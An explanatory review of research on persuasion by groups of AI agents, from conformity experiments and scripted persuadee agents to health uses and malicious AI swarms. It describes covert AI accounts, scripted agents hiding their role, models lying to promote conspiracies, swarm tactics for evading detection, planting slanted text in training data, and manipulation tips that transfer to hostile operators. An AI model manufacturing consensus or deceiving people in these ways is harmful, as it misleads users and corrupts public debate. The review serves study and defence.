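# Persuasion by groups of AI agents: beneficial uses, manipulation of opinion, and safeguards

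## How a group of AI agents can influence a person

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that converses or acts towards a goal under its own name or persona. A group of agents is two or more of them, run by one operator, that address the same person or public. People tend to move towards the opinions of those around them, and social psychologists have measured that tendency since the early twentieth century. Researchers now study whether agreement among agents influences people in a similar way, and what operators can do with that influence.

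A person who thinks that self-driving cars belong on public roads might join a text chat with three AI agents, each with a name, a cartoon face and a colour. A host program introduces the topic and asks for opinions. After the person types theirs, the agents take turns disagreeing: the sensors sometimes fail, the cars collect data that someone could misuse, and it is hard to say who is responsible for an accident. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, set up conversations like this with paid participants, who knew that they were talking to AI. Other participants received the same arguments in the same order from a single agent, so that only the number of speakers differed. One participant in a three-agent group commented on the agents' agreement rather than the quality of their arguments, recalling a closing line that said, roughly, that Bella, Cody and Nathan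 all agreed, "which for a split second made me feel like an outsider."

### Three arrangements

In the open group chat about self-driving cars, the person knows that the other speakers are AI agents and can count them, but may not consider that one operator wrote all their lines.

A subtler method uses a persuadee agent, which joins the user as a fellow listener and is scripted to end up agreeing. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had one agent argue for regular, balanced meals to a human participant and a persuadee agent called Yuu. Some participants had first chatted with Yuu for five turns about exercise, sleep or cleaning. Yuu raised doubts for two turns, then agreed at the third, when the software changed its instructions. Participants could see that Yuu was a "dialogue agent", but the researchers chose that name so that nobody would realise it was there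 to be persuaded. Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea earlier in *Is Two Better than One?*, where participants watched one animated character persuade another to see a film. They compare the set-up to a trial, where lawyers argue with each other to persuade a silent jury.

In the covert arrangement, AI-run accounts pose as members of the public, so readers of a forum don't know that the accounts are artificial or that they share an operator. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) mentions a persuasion experiment that used undisclosed AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. A public backlash led to the experiment's withdrawal. Researchers also fear more elaborate covert operations, called malicious AI swarms, in which many coordinated personas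 operate with little human oversight.

All three arrangements can produce synthetic consensus, which is apparent agreement among many voices that come from one operator. They differ in how much of this the person can see.

### The pull of a majority

The best-known measurements of how a unanimous group influences one person come from the psychologist Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). In groups of seven to nine, male students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The others were told to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never yielded, and some yielded nearly always.

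Asch then varied the number of opponents:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (%) | 3.6 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.2 |

Almost all of the effect is there with three opponents, which is one reason why experimenters so often use three agents.

Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect than adding people to it. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter chose a line that was even further off than the majority's. But in one variant the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and the subjects' errors jumped to about the level of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment. This comparison is directly relevant to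 the persuadee agent, which is scripted to doubt alongside the listener and then join the other side. The parallel is loose, since Asch's subjects were judging a plain fact they could see, while Yuu's listeners had only advice about meals.

Asch's result has held up well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated his line-judging experiment in Bern with 210 recruits and five confederates per group, and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers lowered it to 25%, which is also the average that an earlier review found across 44 strict replications. Franzen and Mader also asked about politics, which AI agents are more likely to discuss than the lengths of lines. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, the conformity rate was 38%.

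### Two reasons to go along

Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right, while others had given in to avoid spoiling his results. In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* named two such motives. Informational influence leads a person to "accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality." Normative influence leads a person to meet others' expectations in order to fit in or avoid ridicule and exclusion.

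Social pressure and the habit of treating others' judgements as evidence usually operate together, so Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate their effects. They gave students Asch's task with three opponents who were wrong on 24 trials. Face to face, students made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Behind partitions, where they pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed answers only as lights, they made 5.92. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the influence that remained without most of the social pressure to people treating others' judgements as evidence. They then told further students behind partitions that they were a team, and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. Belonging to even this loosely formed group more than doubled errors, to 12.47, although the prize rewarded accuracy. Seven of the fifteen students said afterwards that they had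 felt an obligation to the others. Commitment reduced errors, and students behind partitions who wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's made only 1.37.

The two motives also suggest different effects of group size. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005), which reviews theories of conformity and pools 125 Asch-type studies, explains why. If people treat others as evidence, the first voice should count most, because later voices mostly repeat what the person already knows. If people fear standing out, the second and third voices should count for more than the first, because disagreeing with one peer is common and carries no stigma. Bond found that the relation between group size and conformity depends on the setting, in particular on whether people answer in public or in private. No single number of agents is therefore likely to be the most persuasive in every setting.

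### Whether programs count as company

Deutsch and Gerard briefly considered machines, which they thought could inform a person but not make anyone feel left out. They wrote that if an instrument that had always been right contradicted someone's eyes, the person might well change their answer, but this could "hardly be called a normative influence except in the most indirect sense."

Later research on how people use computers complicates that view. In many ways, people treat machines as though they were human, a pattern known as "computers as social actors". The outsider remark fits this pattern, as does the complaint of a participant in one of Song and colleagues' five-agent groups, who felt shut out of a "high school clique". Even a single chatbot can have some effect. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people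 used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. Chatbots that expressed opinions changed people's stance on the topic and how they then talked with a human partner.

Groups of artificial agents do not always produce conformity. Among the earlier robot experiments that Sasaki and Inaba review, one repeated Asch's task with robots and found no significant conformity, another did find it, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people are less willing to adopt ideas from partners they judge to be AI, although this reluctance weakens when agents make up a large share of the group. People do respond socially to programs, but less so when they recognize them as AI, so covert accounts avoid this loss of influence.

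### What agreement among copies is worth

Going along with a majority is often sensible, because when several people have looked into a question separately and reached the same answer, their agreement is good evidence. The less independent their judgments are, the weaker that evidence is.

Suppose that a person considers a claim as likely to be true as false, so that the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that each adviser favours the claim by 1.5 to 1. An adviser does so if, for example, they would endorse the claim 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5. After five of them the odds are

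1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6 to 1,

which is a probability of 7.6 / 8.6, or about 88%. Five rather weak advisers have produced a fairly confident belief.

If all five agents repeat one source, the first endorsement still moves the odds to 1.5 to 1. The other four agents would then endorse the claim whether it was true or false, so each multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 60%. A listener who mistakes the copies for independent advisers will put it at 88%. If the agents run on different models that learned from much the same text, the probability the evidence supports would fall somewhere between 60% and 88%.

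Agreement among scripted agents is even weaker evidence. If the operator decided in advance that every agent would endorse the claim, even the first endorsement would have come whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. Yuu's change of heart at turn three is an example, and it gives the participant no evidence about healthy eating. The number of agents who agree should therefore carry no weight, but a listener can still weigh five different reasons on their merits, because a good reason remains good when a script delivers it.

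The number of speakers can affect people even when they feel no pressure to conform. Kantharaju and colleagues cite experiments by Harkins and Petty in which three strong arguments persuaded people more when three speakers gave one each than when one speaker gave all three. When the arguments were weak, three speakers were less persuasive than one. The apparent explanation is that a new speaker prompts people to think again about what they are hearing. A group of agents could therefore be more persuasive than a single agent, provided that its arguments are good.

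### Compliance, conversion and reactance

Someone who gives in to a group may only be complying, which means agreeing outwardly without changing their private belief. Conversion is a change of private belief, often delayed, after the person has reconsidered the question. The French social psychologist Serge Moscovici linked compliance to majorities and conversion to minorities. He argued that people facing a majority compare their answer with everyone else's and pay little attention to the question itself, while a minority that holds its ground makes them re-examine the question to understand why the minority disagrees.

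Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, tested this by showing 46 students a blue slide that a confederate kept calling green. They told the students that either 18.2% or 81.8% of earlier viewers had also seen green. After each slide, students reported the colour of the afterimage they saw on a white screen. They did not know that blue leaves a yellow-orange afterimage and green a red-purple one. Hardly anyone called the slide green, but the reported afterimages moved towards red-purple only when students had been told that green was the minority view, and most clearly after the confederate had left the room.

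Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon more suggestive than firmly established, and later evidence supports a weaker version of it. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises a meta-analysis in which majorities had more influence than minorities when researchers asked about the issue directly, in public or in private. On indirect private measures, majorities and minorities did not differ in influence.

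Normative pressure from a group of agents may produce more than outward compliance. It can change what a person reads and thinks about, and the resulting belief may last after the chat ends. *Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000) reviews studies in which people who wanted to make a good impression on a partner chose to read arguments that suited the partner, came up with thoughts to match, and kept the resulting attitude when they later answered in private. A meta-analysis of 97 Asch-type studies also found that people agreed with the group no more in public than in private.

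Pressure can also push a person further from the position that others urge on them. One way this can happen is through reactance, the resistance a person feels when their freedom to choose seems threatened. Song and colleagues suggest reactance as a reason why a larger group of agents may persuade no better than a smaller one.

### Dual use and four views of it

The same design for a group of agents can serve people's interests or work against them. Designers could turn a group that helps someone stop smoking into one that fakes public support for a policy with little more than a new script and hidden AI labels. What they learn about group size or timing in one setting will also help in the other.

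People who accept all of this still draw different conclusions. Some think designers should build groups of agents for good ends, because social support already helps people change their habits and agents can supply it cheaply. Others see a greater danger in public debate, where one operator can fake the agreement that citizens use to judge what others think. A third group argues that staged agreement wrongs the person it deceives, even if that person ends up healthier. Sceptics reply to all three that AI persuasion is much weaker in everyday life than in the laboratory, and that both the hopes and the fears are exaggerated.

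## The case for using groups of agents to encourage beneficial change

People who want to build groups of agents for good ends start from social-norm messages, which public campaigns already use. These messages tell people what others do or approve of, in the hope that they will do the same. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) cites a national trial that gave social-norm feedback to general practitioners who prescribed a lot of antibiotics, and a field experiment that used it to encourage energy conservation.

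Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, point out that a campaign using messages like these needs data showing that a real group supports the behaviour. If few people behave that way, the campaign has nothing to report, and people in a mixed population may not agree on what is desirable.

A group of agents could get round this by creating a norm during a conversation. Song and colleagues explain that most existing systems pass on a human norm, for example that half of people recycle their waste. The agents in their study gave opinions as if they were personal ("I think self-driving cars are good"), and the norm came from several agents saying the same thing. Participants noticed this, and one called the agents "like-minded", while another thought they "seemed like a bandwagon".

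Supporters like the idea because the people who most need encouragement often lack it. Someone who wants to stop smoking but whose friends all smoke will rarely hear that quitting is normal. Agents could say so at any hour and for as long as the person wants to talk. But a norm that agents create doesn't describe how people actually behave, so nobody can check it against a survey. An operator could also use the same method to make a rare or harmful habit look ordinary.

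### Proposed uses and earlier coaching systems

Song and colleagues suggest using groups of agents in programmes against smoking and heavy drinking, in diet trackers, in education, and to encourage voluntary acts that help others. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), an article from their department at the National University of Singapore, describes a hypothetical virtual support group for someone who wants to quit smoking or sleep better, and a hypothetical team of tutors who each take a different approach to a subject. Sasaki and Inaba propose an AI companion that works towards the same goal as the user and makes progress first. They also mention marketing and public campaigns, where it is less obvious that the listener benefits.

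Health coaching with several agents is older than these proposals, but its main appeal was variety. In 2020, Huizing and colleagues proposed a "council of virtual coaches" that would argue from several perspectives. Beinema and colleagues' 2021 application, which Song and colleagues cite, matched coaching strategies to users' motivation. However, people who use several agents at once can feel overwhelmed or confused when each offers something different.

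A group that always agrees removes both the confusion and the variety, and it may put people off. In a 2009 experiment that Sasaki and Inaba summarise, Fujiwara and colleagues found that adding more one-sided persuaders made participants feel more alienated and persuaded fewer of them. More recent coaching research doesn't settle the matter. Participants in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) rated its health coach, part of a multi-agent system, above a baseline on most measures, but they were judging the quality of one coach, not the effect of several agents agreeing.

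### A first test with charitable giving

Feng and colleagues piloted a created norm with 29 people. Participants read about the charity Save the Children and chose how much of their $5 payment to donate. They then discussed giving with five agents and chose again. Thirteen people talked with agents that resembled them in characteristics such as ethnicity, gender, age and occupation. The other 16 talked with agents that had randomly chosen identities different from their own.

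With similar agents, the average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, and eight of the 13 people gave more than before. With dissimilar agents, it rose from $0.16 to $0.38, and four of the 16 people gave more. People with similar agents also reported more peer pressure, even though the agents were programs with no money to give. One participant wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

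The pilot did not compare the group with a single agent or with no conversation, so we can't tell from it whether a group was necessary. The agents' arguments, or answering the question twice, may explain some of the rise. The samples are also so small that a few generous people could account for much of the difference between them. If matching agents to the listener does work, it will also work for a fake charity. Feng and colleagues warn that such systems could pressure people into decisions against their own interests.

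### Design advice that works for either aim

In an experiment by Song and colleagues, three agents that disagreed with a participant changed opinions more than a single agent did. The researchers offer designers practical advice based on this experiment, all of which would also help an operator with a hostile aim.

Song and colleagues' simplest suggestion is to have several agents give the advice that one would otherwise give. A chatbot could take on several personas, or a diet app could introduce different agents as the user moves through it. They think this would particularly suit programmes for young people, such as those that try to prevent adolescent smoking, because younger participants tended to be easier to influence. A propagandist could likewise use one set of talking points for any number of accounts, and could use the finding about age to choose targets. Song and colleagues call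 for stronger protection of young users for that reason.

Agents should also visibly belong together. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the agents praised each other's points, with lines such as "I couldn't agree with Cody more", because people feel more pressure from a group than from unconnected individuals. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with teams supports that reasoning. In a covert operation, accounts that answer and praise each other could pass for a friendly community that a newcomer would want to join. Nobody knows how much the praise contributed, because Song and colleagues did not test agents that ignored one another.

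One experiment supports keeping groups of agents small. Five agents made people feel more pressure than one did, but only the group of three produced a significantly larger change of opinion. A well-meaning designer can spare users that pressure by using fewer agents. A hostile operator could also learn not to flood a discussion, since a few accounts may persuade better than dozens while costing less and attracting less attention. The experiment doesn't establish three as the best number, however, because it compared only groups of one, three and five, with about 30 participants for each.

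Users should never feel "ganged up" on. To prevent this, agents could show empathy and listen actively, or a minority of them could take the user's side. NUS Computing likewise recommends including dissenting voices. But in Asch's experiments, a single ally removed most of the majority's influence, so a designer who adds a sincere ally may lose much of what made a group attractive. A manipulator can avoid that loss by having the ally change sides later, as one did in Asch's experiments. A staged argument between two accounts would also look more genuine than instant agreement.

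Two kinds of message may reduce reactance. Before making an argument, agents can tell people that they "might not agree, and that's okay". Afterwards, the agents can say that they respect people's views and thank them for listening. Song and colleagues take both messages from earlier research and didn't try them with a group. In a health programme the reassurance can be true, because the user is free to ignore the advice and the operator accepts that. But a hostile operator can copy the wording to make people less wary.

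### A scripted peer in a conversation about food

The most complete working example of agents jointly promoting a healthy habit is the experiment with Yuu. Sasaki and Inaba recruited 480 people through CrowdWorks, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and assigned 120 to each of four conditions. Each participant talked for five turns with a persuader that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The persuader argued for regular meals, balanced meals or both, depending on where the participant's habits were weak.

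One group talked only to the persuader. In two groups, Yuu joined the conversation and gave in on the third turn, but only one of these groups had an icebreaker chat with Yuu first. In the last group, Yuu had the icebreaker chat but never gave in. The table uses this group as the baseline because its attitude changed least. The figure for the group where Yuu gave in without an icebreaker was calculated by subtraction from the differences Sasaki and Inaba report.

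| Condition | Attitude change compared with the baseline (points on a five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Yuu gives way, after an icebreaker | +0.63 |
| Persuader alone | +0.36 |
| Yuu gives way, no icebreaker | +0.20 |
| Yuu never gives way, after an icebreaker (baseline) | 0 |

The icebreaker clearly helped. Among people who saw Yuu give way, those who had chatted with it first changed by 0.43 points more. Having an unpersuaded Yuu was clearly worse than having none, as people in that group changed by 0.36 points less.

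The most important comparison for a designer, between the group with Yuu and the persuader alone, was inconclusive. The best version with Yuu beat the persuader alone by only 0.27 points, and without an icebreaker the group with Yuu did slightly worse. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results were similar when participants rated how persuasive the persuader was. They rated it about 0.4 points higher when Yuu gave way than when Yuu refused, but no version with Yuu differed significantly from the persuader alone. Sasaki and Inaba conclude that a well-designed persuadee agent can improve persuasion. Their data support an improvement over a persuadee agent that refuses, but not over the persuader alone.

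A hostile operator could be more interested in the refusal than in the agreement. If refusal has the same effect in other settings, one doubter alongside people listening to good medical advice could be enough to weaken the advice's effect.

Yuu's change of mind seems to have had an immediate effect. Participants rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn, and in both groups where Yuu gave way, the ratings jumped between the second turn and the third. With the persuader alone, they climbed more gradually. Yuu's earlier doubts made acceptance lower in the first two turns than it was with the persuader alone. These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because people gave them after the conversation, while reading back through it. Participants had also practised judging whether an agent's replies showed acceptance before the conversation began, which may have taught them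 to look for the moment the experiment was about.

Evidence that Yuu's script works would not settle whether it wrongs participants, who knew that Yuu was artificial but not that it followed a script. The instructions for the icebreaker told the model to make a good impression through empathy and self-disclosure, and not to reveal that persuasion would follow. In one chat, Yuu told a participant that it often piled things up on its desk. Yuu also expressed doubts, which the instructions said were for "helping the Persuader Agent to persuade more effectively". The procedure that Sasaki and Inaba describe ends with a questionnaire, without any explanation of Yuu's role.

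Nobody measured what the participants ate afterwards. In the first questionnaire, participants reported how often they ate three meals a day, or whether they considered nutritional balance. In the second, straight after the conversation, they reported what they would like to do in future. Many people wish for better habits than they have, so some "change" would probably have appeared without any persuasion. This affects all four groups, so the comparisons between them are still largely valid, but the scores can't show that anyone's diet improved.

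### What single agents have achieved

The strongest evidence that a persuasive AI can benefit people comes from conversations with one agent about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, over about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

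Confidence fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. These effects are large, at 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread of answers in a sample). The drop in the first experiment had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

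These effect sizes predate a correction to the data. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

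Later trials tested the method on more contentious subjects. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that there had been fraud in the 2020 election. Tailored conversations reduced their confidence in that belief, most of all among the firmest believers. *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* (Rand) reports another experiment, with 1,224 people who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The conversations weakened that belief and also improved opinions of Jews among people who had started with unfavourable ones.

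In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, participants believed conspiracy theories about a recent attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Talking to a model about these theories reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet. People who had this conversation were also half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about a second attempt two months later.

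A single agent can also be used for the opposite purpose. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people reported more trust in AI after hearing the case for the conspiracy than the case against. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the conspiracy, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief.

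The helpful conversations worked mainly because they gave people good counterevidence, which one agent can deliver, and this is awkward for supporters of groups. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which ones mattered. Their standard conversation lowered believers' confidence by 10.9 points. When they warned people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, the drop was 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, and the drop was only 3.8 points. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. Believers changed their minds even when most of the people close to them shared the belief.

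Supporters can reply that a conspiracy theory is a mistake about facts, while most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous. Smokers may instead lack company in quitting, which a group could provide. This is plausible, but the experiments with groups of agents haven't tested it over time. Song and colleagues ran one session of less than an hour, and the donation and healthy-eating experiments each took about half an hour. None of the three teams reports contacting participants again, so these experiments don't show whether a group of agents helped anyone quit smoking, eat better or keep giving to charity afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to give some people a group of agents and others a single agent with the same advice, then check months later what they had done.

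## The case that groups of agents endanger public debate

An operator who uses the covert arrangement can leave agents among the public for months. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that this endangers democracy. The article, published in *Science*, revises a 2025 preprint of the same title. Its 22 authors include Pennycook and Rand, who worked on the conversations with conspiracy believers, so the group includes people who see some good in persuasive AI.

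The argument starts with the claim that agents have made it cheap to run many convincing personas together. These personas can fake agreement among citizens. Citizens then either believe the agreement is real and change their opinions, or grow suspicious and stop taking part in public discussion. The claim that faked agreement changes opinions has the least evidence.

### How a swarm differs from a botnet

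A botnet here is a set of automated accounts that one operator controls. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe older bots as repetitive, brittle and poor at conversation. Human operators wrote more plausible posts but were slow and expensive, so campaigns had to choose between cheap accounts and convincing ones. The left column of the table lists the five properties that Schroeder and colleagues use to define a malicious AI swarm.

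| Malicious AI swarm | Older botnet |
|---|---|
| Accounts keep a stable identity and remember past exchanges | Accounts have simple profiles and cannot hold a conversation |
| Accounts share an aim but vary their tone and content | Accounts repeat the same messages |
| Accounts adapt in real time to people and to the platform | Accounts follow a rigid script until someone rewrites it |
| The swarm needs little human oversight | People write the posts and schedule them |
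| The swarm can work across several platforms | Each extra platform means more human work |

Working across platforms is the least distinctive of the five properties, because human-run campaigns have done it too. The larger change is that one system can combine all five.

Nobody has clearly documented such a system in use. In a follow-up about Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, write that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They place AI-assisted campaigns on a ladder with four levels:

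1. People use models to write, translate or vary posts.
2. Many synthetic personas post in a coordinated way, but people still direct them.
3. Agents change their messages and targets in response to feedback, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. This level is speculative.

By this standard, neither a large volume of AI-written posts nor a thousand accounts reposting one operator's text on a schedule is a swarm. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect hybrid campaigns to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and trusted accounts while models supply volume and translation.

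### Five capabilities

The other capabilities build on coordination. One operator gives thousands of personas a storyline, each agent adapts it to its conversation, and the agents periodically synchronise with a central node. When the news changes, every account can take up the new line within moments without any two posting the same words. Schroeder and colleagues speculate that agents might eventually develop their own norms and division of labour, which would leave defenders with no chain of command to trace. So far, researchers have studied this mostly in simulation, as in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025).

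Agents can enter a community by mapping who follows whom, working out what each group believes, and joining with posts that suit it. People seem willing to follow them. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of participants who could follow a bot did so at least once, and over half of those followed it for all three rounds. That bot moved beliefs towards the truth, but a hostile operator would benefit from the same willingness.

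Detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so a swarm would use realistic photographs, local slang and irregular posting times to avoid detection. This variety may be hard to achieve. In the experiment reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, people and agents repeatedly described the same abstract shape to changing partners. Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions were already far more alike than the people's, because the agents shared a model and its habits of expression. An operator would have to counteract that tendency. Models are also weaker in many African languages, which makes it easier for local people to spot fake local accounts, although Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that automated detectors are weaker in those languages too.

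Self-optimisation relies on A/B testing, in which an operator shows different people two versions of a message and keeps the more successful one. With enough feedback, according to Schroeder and colleagues, swarms may run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions at machine speed. In the preprint, they added that people will still steer swarms in the near term, and that no swarm can improve without measurable feedback. Existing trials are small. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) reports an experiment with bots that adapt through trial and reward. The experiment recruited 225 people, but only 86 took an active part.

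The remaining capability is permanent presence. Agents do not get tired, so they can spend months as ordinary members of a community before they promote anything. Schroeder and colleagues think such agents could gradually change a community's language, symbols and identity. The experiments with groups of agents lasted only a single session, which is far too short to test that.

### The routes to harm

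Schroeder and colleagues call the ways swarms could cause harm "conditional claims that may materialize". They expect the most harm where platforms reward coordinated posting, rarely check who is behind it, and earn more from engagement than from authenticity. They treat some of their premises as documented: models write persuasive text cheaply, deepfakes appeared in several 2024 election campaigns, and trust in institutions has fallen. Their account of what swarms would do under these conditions is a projection.

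To create a synthetic consensus, agents would seed one narrative in many unrelated communities and "like" each other's posts. Someone who saw the same opinion among conservatives, progressives and gardeners might conclude that nearly everyone held it. Some evidence suggests that AI comments can at least attract attention. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* describes a study of more than 106,000 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform with a bot called CommentRobot. The bot's comments drew more people into the discussion, who often replied to each other rather than to the bot. But the study examined a single bot rather than a group of accounts posing as a majority.

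**Loss of independence.** The average of many people's estimates is often better than an expert's, because individual errors cancel out. They cancel only if they are independent. Suppose that each person's estimate is typically wrong by 10 units. The average of 100 independent estimates is typically wrong by 10 / √100 = 1 unit. If everyone reads the same swarm and their errors become slightly correlated, at 0.1, the typical error of the average is

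10 × √((1 + 99 × 0.1) / 100) ≈ 3.3 units.

Asking 10,000 people instead of 100 would reduce this only to about 3.2. If the swarm also pushes everyone in one direction, it adds an error that averaging can't remove.

Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, tested a small version of this with 176 Americans, who judged whether political news stories were real. Everyone saw three comments by people, and some also saw three bot comments, or three bot replies, that argued for the wrong answer. Both kinds of bot reduced accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, mainly on stories that conflicted with the participant's politics. Participants also became less willing to share real news, though no more willing to share fake news. Because the bots added arguments as well as voices, the experiment can't separate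 the effect of apparent agreement from the effect of the arguments.

A swarm of AI agents could also tell each community a different story, in the way its members talk, until groups share too few facts to reach a compromise. Schroeder and colleagues raise this as a possibility but cite no case of it happening. The method is also hard to combine with synthetic consensus, which makes divided groups appear to agree. An operator could use the two methods on different issues, but the harms would not simply add up.

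**Planted text.** An operator can publish large amounts of slanted text written for machines instead of people, a method sometimes called LLM grooming. Web crawlers collect the text, developers train models on it, and the models then repeat the slant to users who have never seen the original pages. Chatbots that search the web may pick up such pages sooner, without retraining.

Schroeder and colleagues say that this is already happening, citing the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network. It copies articles across hundreds of domains that are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that the articles are meant for web crawlers. This indicates the network's purpose, but not how much of its text survives the filtering that developers apply to training data. Evidence for the later steps comes from other cases. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research by Waight and colleagues,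 who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on it can make open-weight models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated topics, and found that attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards whichever side the AI summary took. Each step has some support, but no one has traced a planted claim from a fake website to a changed opinion.

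A group of agents could carry out **coordinated harassment**, in which thousands of personas abuse a journalist, a politician or their relatives, adapt to the replies, and look like spontaneous public anger. The target might leave public life before investigators worked out what was happening. This route is also a projection, but it needs fewer assumptions than the others because the operator only has to wear down one person, without convincing anybody.

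**Withdrawal from public discussion.** If people suspect that machines write much of what they read, they may trust nobody online and retreat into private groups. An operator could even benefit from being caught, because exposure spreads the same suspicion. People would also accuse genuine users of being bots. Schroeder and colleagues say that the move into closed groups has begun, and that these groups can be safer and better run but expose people to fewer opposing views.

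The evidence that bots drive people apart is weak. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) reports that ties among people involved in Black Lives Matter activism thinned more where bots had more ties to those people. Adjusting for the number of people and how active they were shrank the association by about a third, and even the fuller models explained only about 6% of the variation. Bots may also have gathered in groups whose ties were already thinning.

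Schroeder and colleagues mention further possibilities, including campaigns to keep particular voters at home. In the most extreme one, steady doubt about courts and electoral commissions might lead people to accept a postponed election.

### From faked agreement to changed beliefs

Bots can easily produce large numbers of posts. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week contest in which 108 teams of Australian students built bots to influence an invented election. The bots wrote just over 7 million posts, about 65,000 per team and 60% of all content on the mock platform. But the 4,000 voters were also language models, so the contest provides little evidence of how real voters would respond.

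Larger simulations have the same problem. Olejnik and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the *Science* article, released 1,000 agents among 10,000 simulated civilians. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by about 0.13 more than in matched runs without the agents, and in a separate run trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 more. However, the software assumes that posts change beliefs, which is the point in doubt. It calculates each change by multiplying the persuasiveness of a post by the civilian's trust in its source and several other factors. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

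The best test with human participants used comments written by people rather than AI agents. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) varied the comments under posts by Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. In a survey experiment, 3,868 people each viewed three posts. Some saw no comments, some saw two supportive comments under every post, and some saw two opposing ones. Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organisation by 0.12 standard deviations and cut the share of people who promised it part of a possible lottery prize from 73% to about 68%. Supportive comments had no significant effect on either.

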